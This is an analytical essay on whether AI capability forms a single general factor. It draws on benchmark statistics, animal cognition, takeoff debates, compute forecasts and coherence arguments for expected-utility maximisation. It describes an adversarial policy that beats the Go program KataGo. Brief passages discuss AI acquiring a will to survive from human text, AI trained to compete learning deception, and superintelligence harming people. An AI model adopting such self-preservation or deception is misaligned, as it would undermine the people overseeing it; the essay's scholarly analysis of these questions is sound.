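AI researchers test models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. We can use the same statistics by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Early studies found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) in 29 language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one factor that influenced every benchmark and accounted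 for 65.6% of the variance, alongside a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They called the broad factor "artificial general ability".

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in their scores. That implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between benchmarks. If a single factor explained 40% of the variance in ten human tests, the average correlation would be roughly half that. The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks of the same kind.

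Epoch AI used this regularity to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each benchmark, the index fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected result at each level of capability. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and compares the index to an IQ test.

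In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind the index, which then covered thirty-nine benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The rest looked mostly like noise, except for one component of borderline significance. Models that score highly on it are good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models all belonged to Anthropic's Claude family.

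Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The difference matters for forecasts of superintelligence, because only in the deep world should a system that gets better at programming also get better at tasks nobody trained it for.

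### Other reasons for benchmarks to agree

Much of the correlation may come from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released in the same year, but developers raise the average score on each by 10 points a year. If scores within each year have a standard deviation of 5 points, the two skills will correlate at 0.89 over five years of releases. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and that this inflates the correlations. Psychologists avoid the equivalent mistake by comparing children with others of the same age.

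Scale has a similar effect. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, scores on the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in its network. Large models also learn from much the same text, which covers law, chemistry and programming, so a model that absorbs more of it improves in all three. Scale and data thus raise many scores together without being a common ability, just as good nutrition can make children both taller and better at reading.

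The choice of benchmarks matters too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its 75% figure partly to the limits of current testing, because many benchmarks measure the same thing. Developers can also optimise their models for well-known benchmarks. Most models have scores for only some of the tests, and Epoch AI's 2025 analysis estimated the missing scores from the five most similar cases, which could also make the data look more regular than they are.

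The sample consists almost entirely of general-purpose models. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. If the sample included hundreds of chess engines and weather-forecasting programs, the first component would probably account for much less of the variation in scores. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual benchmark, absent from the training data, still correlates with the first component. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual.

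### Strange intelligence

Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a more careful version of this pluralist argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that it reduces to one number, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no uniquely correct way to sort them into types or weight each type. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

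*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, describes three hypothetical systems with scores out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability.

| System | Social, spatial, scientific | Sum | Product | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mixed | 20, 20, 5 | 45 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 110 | 2,500 | 5 |

The post uses the product of each system's abilities to represent how powerful it is. The specialist ranks first by sum and by product, but the all-rounder ranks first by weakest ability, which might be what matters in a project that needs all three.

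Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns, and to make surprising errors even where it excels. One of their examples is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet the program mislabels it. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that such programs respond consistently to features that are in the image but invisible to people. Critics conclude from these errors that the program never understood the picture, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

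Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that any weighting is partly arbitrary, but this matters only when reasonable weightings disagree. They seldom disagree much about people, because people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. This pattern is hard to reconcile with Howard Gardner's view, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. But a correlation among people doesn't show that reasonable weightings would agree when comparing people with machines. One commenter on the 2014 post said the human correlation "need not exist for AIs".

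### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a good test of the argument because it is a single domain with an established rating scale. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateurs could beat the attacker. It won mainly by letting KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounding and capturing the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect until too late. A human expert learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

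KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. No single ranking can represent all three results. Members of the same team later found that some defences protected against the known attack, but that newly trained attackers could still beat every defended program tested.

This is strong evidence that a system can be superhuman in a domain and still make errors there that a competent person would avoid. KataGo's rating is still useful because it correctly predicts that KataGo will beat almost everyone who plays normally, but it doesn't predict what happens against an opponent who searches for its flaws. Similarly, if we knew that a superintelligence was far better than people on average, we still wouldn't know whether it had an exploitable weakness or where to look for one.

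### Human yardsticks and uneven profiles

General-purpose models are also uneven across domains. Most people score near-perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. By the end of August 2026, the best models had outscored every group of people, including experts, on tests of scientific knowledge. They had probably also outscored the average person on abstract puzzles, though not the experts. Their abilities were still uneven, but they were improving in their weakest areas.

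Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep an advantage on some tasks for as long as human and machine architectures differ. That forecast could turn out to be false if developers continue this trend of filling the gaps. The trend wouldn't affect their argument that no weighting is uniquely correct, because that argument doesn't depend on how well any system performs.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) openly uses a human standard, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted model of human abilities that places g at the top and broad abilities, such as reasoning in novel situations and acquired knowledge, below it. The test covers ten cognitive domains, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under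 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

The separate domain scores show serious gaps that a single total would hide. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory would score 90%, though it might be useless in any job that people learn over several months. The equal weights are a convention, and so is the limit of 10% per domain, which prevents superhuman knowledge from making up for missing memory. The ten domains come from research on how people's abilities vary, and a machine's abilities may not divide along the same lines. The definition is therefore useful for assessing whether a machine can do what an educated person can, but it can't measure how far a machine has surpassed people.

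### When a rough ordering is enough

A defender of the single scale can concede that it is inexact and partly arbitrary. The decathlon's points table is arbitrary too, but an athlete who wins nine of the ten events will come first under almost any sensible table. A rough ordering can also predict real-world results. When the Epoch Capabilities Index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Such predictions work best for large gaps. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 models, warns that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise, so a small difference in rank may mean nothing.

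As with the Legg–Hutter score, the weights don't affect the ranking if a system is better than people at every task. A superintelligence only has to be better in nearly every domain, so people may still do better at some tasks, but those tasks would need a great deal of weight to put people ahead overall. Suppose a system leads people by 20 points on 99 tasks and trails them by 40 points on one. People score higher overall only if that one task has more than a third of the total weight. This is a good reply to the claim that "smarter than humans" can never mean anything.

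Chilson and Schwitzgebel could respond that "nearly every" depends on how we count tasks, since we can divide one task into fifty. More importantly, a single ability might deserve a third of the weight. A system that couldn't learn from experience would be at a disadvantage in any long project, whatever its other strengths. The reply also only covers comparisons between a superintelligence and people. If one superhuman system is better at physics and another at persuasion, which one ranks higher still depends on the weights.

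A system can also be dangerous without being ahead on nearly every task. The 2014 post suggests that the most dangerous AI might have only a minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow domain. A commenter compared the system with scores of 100, 5 and 5 to a dictator who is brilliant at manipulating people and taking power, but stupid about what to do with it.

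## What can human and animal minds tell us about minds of another kind?

The correlations between test scores in people, mice and dogs describe those species. Using them, or any other fact about natural minds, to predict what a superintelligence would be like raises a sampling problem, because natural minds are not independent examples. All animals with brains are related, have bodies that need food and can die, and exist because their ancestors reproduced. If every known animal has some trait, the reason may be that any mind needs it, or only that a mortal body shaped by natural selection needs it, and studying more species would not tell us which.

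### What ravens and apes have in common

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, partly solves the problem. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago. Mammals have a cortex with six layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain has no such layers, though recent work has found some resemblance in how the cells are organised. If ravens and apes do equally well on the same tests, the abilities they test can't depend on a layered cortex or on anything else that only mammals have.

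Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, compared the test scores of eight hand-raised ravens with earlier results from chimpanzees and orangutans. They adapted tests that other researchers had designed for children and these apes, so that a bird could choose by pointing or pecking with its beak. Nine tasks concerned the physical world and six social understanding. In one, the experimenter shook an empty cup, and the raven had to infer from the silence that the food was in the other cup. In another, the raven watched a person try and fail to open one of two cups, and had to choose the cup the person wanted. The ravens took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, although one dropped out during the second round.

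The ravens did about as well as the apes on quantities and on reading intentions, slightly worse on causal reasoning and communication, and clearly worse on spatial tasks, such as tracking food that has been moved. The ravens' scores hardly changed between four and sixteen months of age. With only eight birds, the study could have missed real differences. The overall test of whether the gap between species varied with the type of task gave p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, though Pika and colleagues call it significant. They do not claim that their birds represent all ravens, or that ravens and apes solve the tasks by the same processes.

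Ravens also avoid a problem with using our own species as evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. We would find intelligence in our own lineage however unlikely it was, because otherwise we would not be here to look, but our existence does not guarantee that we would find clever birds too.

But convergence only rules out causes that the two lineages don't share, and ravens and apes share a good deal. Their last common ancestor already had a brain, and one region of it is still organised in a strikingly similar way in birds and mammals. Their social lives are alike too. *Why are ravens smart?* (Bugnyar, 2023) reports that ravens that forage in groups meet repeatedly, form bonds and have a hierarchy of rank. Chimpanzees under attack exaggerate their screams if a listener ranks at least as high as the attacker, and *What constitutes “social complexity” and “social intelligence” in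 birds?* reports that ravens use their social knowledge in many of the ways that primates do. The comparison therefore supports a claim about animals that compete for food and depend on long-term partners, but it is much weaker evidence about a program that has no rivals and doesn't eat.

### Two ways to misjudge another species

C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of comparative psychology, worried that his colleagues would see human thought in animals on weak evidence. His rule, known as Morgan's canon, was that researchers should not attribute an action to a higher psychological process if a lower one can fairly explain it. If a dog opens a gate, for instance, a researcher should consider whether the dog first lifted the latch by accident and then repeated what had worked.

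Many psychologists take Morgan's canon to mean that they should assume a lower process explains an animal's behaviour until someone proves otherwise. On a weaker reading, they should withhold judgement while a lower and a higher process both fit the evidence. Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that people have often misread the canon as a general ban on explaining behaviour by mental states. The weaker reading is the better rule, because the claim that an animal only reacts to cues also needs evidence.

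The canon doesn't prevent the opposite mistake of judging other species against an exaggerated picture of human performance, which Buckner (2013) calls "anthropofabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have some success in responding to what another chimpanzee can see when the two are competing, but largely fail when they need to cooperate. Some researchers count this as a limited theory of mind, but Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics require the ability to reason explicitly about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings, so the sceptics are comparing chimpanzees' usual behaviour with the best human performance.

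An animal may also have good reason to be inaccurate. Suppose a subordinate animal loses 100 times as much by missing signs of a dominant animal's anger as by running away needlessly. It should then run whenever the chance of anger exceeds about 1%, so it may often run when the dominant animal isn't angry. An observer who scored only its accuracy would wrongly conclude that it was bad at recognising anger.

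Test conditions can also mask an ability. Pika and colleagues describe an experiment in which four species of parrot scored no better than chance on every scale of a similar set of tests, although other researchers have credited parrots with remarkable abilities. The parrots' testers had not raised them, whereas the ravens' testers had raised the ravens from three weeks old. Even so, the ravens scored poorly on the spatial tests, which is surprising for birds that hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food.

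### Competence and performance in language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI. They distinguish performance (how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task) from competence (its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions). A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student who knows the subject may perform badly. AI researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability it tests, but they seldom consider that a model may have the ability and still fail.

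Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a subject many words earlier. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no guidance. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which critics expect near-perfect grammar from a model but ignore people's slips when judging what people know.

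The required answer format can also affect how well a model does on a test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that asks whether someone in a story will act on a false belief. A model that can't reply in the required format may still reveal an understanding of the story by giving the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

Researchers may also dismiss a success because the system achieved it in an unfamiliar way, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. The test should be whether the method works in new cases. A network that learns a general method of addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, but a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table.

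This defence of the models could go too far. If defenders can blame the test for every failure, no result will count against a model. Lampinen's experiment avoids this problem because he removed the supposed obstacle and performance improved. Researchers need to make a similar check in a dispute over letter puzzles. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or surpass the average person on puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models did badly without a tool. If they are right, a model that can run a program to do the counting should solve the scrambled puzzles too.

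Whether performance or competence matters more depends on why someone is asking. A company that wants reliable work from a system needs it to perform well. Someone who wants to know whether a system could do harm needs to know its competence, because a model that fails at a task can succeed when the same model is given more time to reason.

### The gap between chimpanzees and people

Some arguments about how fast AI might improve also draw on biology. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago. Human brains are only three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and work in much the same way, yet humans have vastly greater abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, takes this as evidence that a modest change to a mind can hugely increase its abilities, and that AI may make such a jump.

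*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, examines an influential reply from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a long time. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should find such changes early, and progress should be smoother.

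In his post, Ngo is 50% confident that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and 30% confident that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. He thinks they may spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defends Christiano with an example. A physics student who takes up abstract algebra will learn it unusually quickly, so a graph of algebra skill would show a sudden jump while physics skill rose steadily. The jump appears only because the student hadn't been trying to learn algebra before.

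Another explanation is that much of the change happened outside the brain. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope points out that what animals learn during their lives dies with them. People pass on part of what they learn, so knowledge accumulates. Ngo's post shows that small improvements in copying can then have large effects. If each person who learns a skill has a 90% chance of passing it on correctly, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 generations. At 95%, it lasts for an average of 20.

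Human history supports the cultural explanation. People had brains much like ours for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote, so much of the gap between what chimpanzees and modern humans can do arose without a comparable change in the brain. Brains still matter, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn to read or do science. Jessica Cantlon, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* that small increases in processing power were enough for big leaps in intelligence. Both accounts may be partly right, because a modest gain in brain capacity could have made cumulative culture possible.

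If culture did produce most of the gap between human and animal minds, that gap gives little reason to expect a sudden jump when developers make a language model larger. Such models already learn from people's accumulated knowledge, so they can't gain access to it again. A jump would be more plausible if developers found a way for millions of copies of a system to keep and share everything each copy learns. That would resemble the start of human culture, but with almost perfect copying of knowledge.

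### How much computation a brain needs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used the brain to forecast when AI would match human abilities. Cotra estimated in several ways how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system. Some estimates started from the computation that a human brain performs, and one from the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. She took a weighted average of these estimates. She then projected how much computation developers could afford each year, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and looked for the year in which it would reach the required amount. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

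One of the lower estimates, based on the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, was about 10^24 operations. The largest training runs had reached that figure by the end of 2021, but none had produced a system that matched an adult. Cotra herself had thought this estimate unlikely to be right.

Scott Alexander compared the forecast with later developments in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But they had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and according to Epoch AI's data the figure was 200%, enough to cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead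 of 3.6-fold. Crossing a trillionfold gap takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Using Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's model moves its median date from 2043 to 2030.

The largest error was therefore in Cotra's figure for algorithms, which did not depend on brains. She had taken it mainly from one study of image-recognition programs, and said she had spent the least time on this part of the model. It is harder to judge whether the brain was a good guide. Alexander observes that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so the average is close to the most plausible estimate based on a human brain. He is unsure whether this shows that the method worked or that Cotra was lucky.

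The speed of algorithmic progress also weakens the idea that AI needs some fixed amount of computation. If efficiency triples every year, a result that takes a given amount of computation today will take less than half a percent of it in five years. The amount needed also depends on the method. The brain is proof that a physical system can achieve human-level intelligence with a certain amount of computation, but we can't infer from it how much a different design would need.

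Even among animals, brain size can be a poor guide to ability. In a study of 36 species, animals had to get food from a transparent cylinder by going round to an open end instead of reaching straight for it. Species with larger brains did better, and great apes did best. But Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) found in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* that these three birds matched the apes with much smaller brains. Part of the reason may be that songbird brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that cats match the apes too, and suggests that performance depends on the size of the apparatus, not the brain.

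### Must a capable system resemble an animal?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology and AI, objects to the assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. An animal has one point of view and carries out one sequence of actions, and its lineage continues only if bodies survive long enough to reproduce. AI systems have no such history, so they could be like us but don't have to be. A developer could run ten thousand copies of a program for a minute each, combine their answers and delete them all, and this would work even if no copy did anything to preserve itself.

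Drexler adds that models of rational agents are themselves anthropomorphic, because people invented them as idealised models of human actors. That origin doesn't refute the models, since people probably first used numbers to count their possessions, and numbers apply just as well to stars. But it is a reason to check each assumption against the system being modelled. For example, a theory about one decision-maker with one lasting set of preferences may not fit ten thousand short-lived copies of a system.

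Drexler's objection is about what developers could build, which may differ from what they do build. Customers want systems that can carry out long projects without supervision, and this demand could produce some animal-like traits even in systems that never had to struggle to reproduce.

Stuart Russell points out that AI systems can pick up the will to survive by imitating people. The same is true of fear, loyalty and the desire for status. These traits all evolved in people, so language models have an indirect connection to our evolutionary history, but it is uncertain how closely they resemble us. A model that can convincingly continue a frightened person's diary has learned what frightened people write. Further evidence is needed to show that fear, or anything like it, affects what the model does when it manages someone's email.

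The resemblance may also weaken as developers rely less on imitation. Millière and Rathkopf describe reasoning models that are trained further by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers in subjects such as maths. A correct proof is rewarded whether or not a person would have thought of it. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on language models has to begin with human abilities, since these are the ones we know, but they treat these abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions a model has to meet.

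In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject both human and mechanical stereotypes of AI, even in arguments for conclusions they share. They reject the argument that AI systems will turn on us because they resent unpaid work, since it attributes human emotions to machines. They also reject the argument that AI systems will destroy us by carrying out a task without ever knowing that we wanted something else, because it relies on the assumption that a machine can't understand what people mean.

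In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, said that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had thought that a computer could not see the long-term consequences of such a sacrifice. Deep Blue found its moves without the kind of intuition he had in mind, by searching enormous numbers of continuations and judging the resulting positions by fairly simple rules. It won their rematch a year later. Kasparov was wrong to think that good moves could come only from a mind that worked like his. He was not entirely wrong about intuition, since today's best programs combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without searching ahead, and they play worse without that network.

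Yudkowsky and Soares recommend looking at how a system is made and how it behaves. This is good advice but hard to follow, because developers know how they train a system but can't work out everything the training will produce. The advice also doesn't establish their prediction that a superintelligence would probably be indifferent to people and might kill them as a side effect. That prediction needs further evidence about which goals training instils.

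### Tracing a trait to its cause

A trait in animals or people gives us reason to expect the same trait in an AI system only to the extent that the cause of the trait is also present in the system. Sometimes the cause is the task itself, as when an agent wants food from a transparent cylinder and has to go round to the open end, whatever the agent is made of. Ravens deceive other ravens, perhaps because rivals steal the food they hide. If competition is the cause, we might expect deception from AI systems that developers train to compete with one another, but ravens give us no reason to expect it from a program that translates documents.

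Sometimes a trait has several causes, and only some of them apply to another kind of mind. For example, a system that had learned nothing from human text might share our practical reasons for staying alive but not our fear of death. In other cases, such as the gap between chimpanzees and people, researchers disagree about the cause, which makes the analogy weaker evidence until they agree.

When an analogy fails this test, we lose one reason to expect the trait, but the trait may still appear for another reason. Deep Blue, for example, sacrificed a pawn without the intuition that leads a grandmaster to do so.

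## Must a highly capable mind maximise expected utility?

Drexler suspected that models of rational agents are idealised descriptions of people. Defenders of these models say they have a better basis than human psychology. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants, and that a highly capable agent won't do that. This is the main argument for the choice claim, that all capable minds choose by the same rules, and it would justify the utility function that Omohundro gave his chess robot. The argument combines a theorem with a prediction about what capable systems will be like.

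### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries. A lottery, in this sense, is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain outcome is a lottery with one entry. They laid down four axioms for an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
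- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise to a gamble that gives Y with the same probability and Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and it prefers Y for certain to some other gamble between X and Z.

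The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

We can derive an agent's utilities from its preferences between gambles. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We give coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. At some probability of coffee, the agent will be indifferent between a gamble on coffee or water and a certain cup of tea. If that probability is 70%, tea has a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace tea with this gamble in any lottery, so an even chance of tea or water is worth the same as a 35% chance of coffee and otherwise water. Every lottery over the three drinks reduces in this way to some chance of coffee, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

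The utilities only summarise what the agent already prefers. An agent that wants to count blades of grass can satisfy the axioms as easily as one that wants to cure diseases. The theorem has no premise about intelligence and doesn't show that breaking the axioms carries any penalty, so the claim that capable agents will satisfy them needs a separate argument.

### Paying to go in a circle

The usual argument is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity, and will pay 1 for any swap to something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. It now holds A again and has lost 3. Its strategy was dominated, meaning another available strategy (here, refusing every offer) was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

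This simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and knows that they stop as soon as it refuses one. It can then reason backwards. If it holds B, it will pay for A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A at a total cost of 3. Refusing the second offer means keeping C at a cost of 1, which it prefers. It therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps contains more elaborate sequences for agents that know every offer in advance.

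Other money pumps exploit violations of independence. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky adapts one from a psychology experiment. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice only halves the chances of winning in the first, so independence requires the same preference in both.

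Yudkowsky then imagines a switch set to the certain million. Someone will toss a coin. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whatever the switch selects. Before the toss, a person with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble, preferring a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the same person pays another penny to move the switch back. That person now has two pennies less than if they had left the switch alone.

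### From wasted pennies to powerful machines

Few agents ever meet somebody with a money pump, but Yudkowsky has a better example that doesn't need one. Robert runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that would save a hundred patients, he has wasted money and lives. Choosing the training instead would have saved 99 more people and left him with $990,000 more. If no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, Robert's choices must be consistent with a single price per life, except for options too large for the money he has left. This is true even if he has no price in mind or thinks it wrong to set one.

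The same reasoning applies to any agent that has several uses for limited time, money or energy. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if an agent never defeats its own purposes, we can view its choices as coherent, meaning consistent with a single set of preferences. Such arguments are called coherence arguments. A sufficiently advanced machine would not visibly defeat its own purposes, so by default we should expect it to look at least approximately like an expected-utility maximiser.

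He concedes that his demonstrations are not proofs and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he adds that if a machine far more intelligent than people went in circles because avoiding them was too hard to compute, people wouldn't notice the circles either. His conclusion is therefore weaker than it first appears, because it concerns what observers can detect. People may also detect more than he expects, since they found and exploited a flaw in the superhuman Go program KataGo.

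In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) argues that the mathematics cited to show that a highly capable mind must maximise expected utility doesn't support that conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Yudkowsky believes the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies, but Thornley points out that this theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Some defenders answer that "coherence theorem" was always a loose name for a family of results, each linking one kind of self-defeat to one kind of inconsistency. That may excuse the name, but it doesn't prove that these partial results together imply a full utility function.

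### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion, even if proved, would not rule out any behaviour. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to each action the agent would take, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other action. The agent maximises this function perfectly. A robot that twitches at random also maximises a utility function of this kind, and so does the agent that paid 3 to get back to A, because its function assigns more utility to the round trip than to staying put.

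Paying to end up where one started isn't always foolish. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly out and come home. The passenger doesn't mind, because she wanted the trip. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and that some possible systems may have no such preferences.

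Shah also asks us to imagine a universe without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. The independence and continuity axioms hardly matter there, so the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be very surprising if that alone made a machine dangerous. Shah does think people are likely to build systems that pursue goals, but he argues that this is a forecast about people and their methods, which can't be derived from a theorem about utility.

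One reply is to restrict what utility may depend on. If it depends only on the state of the world at a moment, including what the agent owns, then no agent that values money can justify the round trip, which leaves it with the same item and 3 less in money. This restriction gives the theory content but excludes some ordinary values. Somebody who won't lie even when a lie would produce a better result cares how the result comes about. Competition won't necessarily eliminate such scruples, which may be useful because others prefer to deal with partners who keep their word. A looser restriction would allow preferences about whole stretches of the future but exclude preferences about the agent's own present actions. Either restriction is an assumption about what a particular agent wants.

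Another reply is that the function made of 1s and 0s explains nothing, because it is as long as a complete description of the agent's behaviour. A utility function is informative when it is much shorter than the behaviour it accounts for, as "win at chess" is much shorter than a list of moves for every position. This is a good reason to ignore Shah's function when describing a chess program, but we still have to find out whether a short function accounts for another system's behaviour.

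The best reply comes from how developers train AI systems. They increasingly set long tasks and reward only the result, such as a program that runs or a proof that passes a check. A system that wastes effort going in circles gets less reward, so training weakens the habit, whether the system does it out of confusion or because it prefers it. This training supplies the premise that Shah found missing, because it favours systems whose behaviour is organised around outcomes. But the pressure acts only on situations that occur in training, and the outcomes it rewards usually concern one task. A system can become excellent at repairing software without acquiring any preference about what the world is like a year later.

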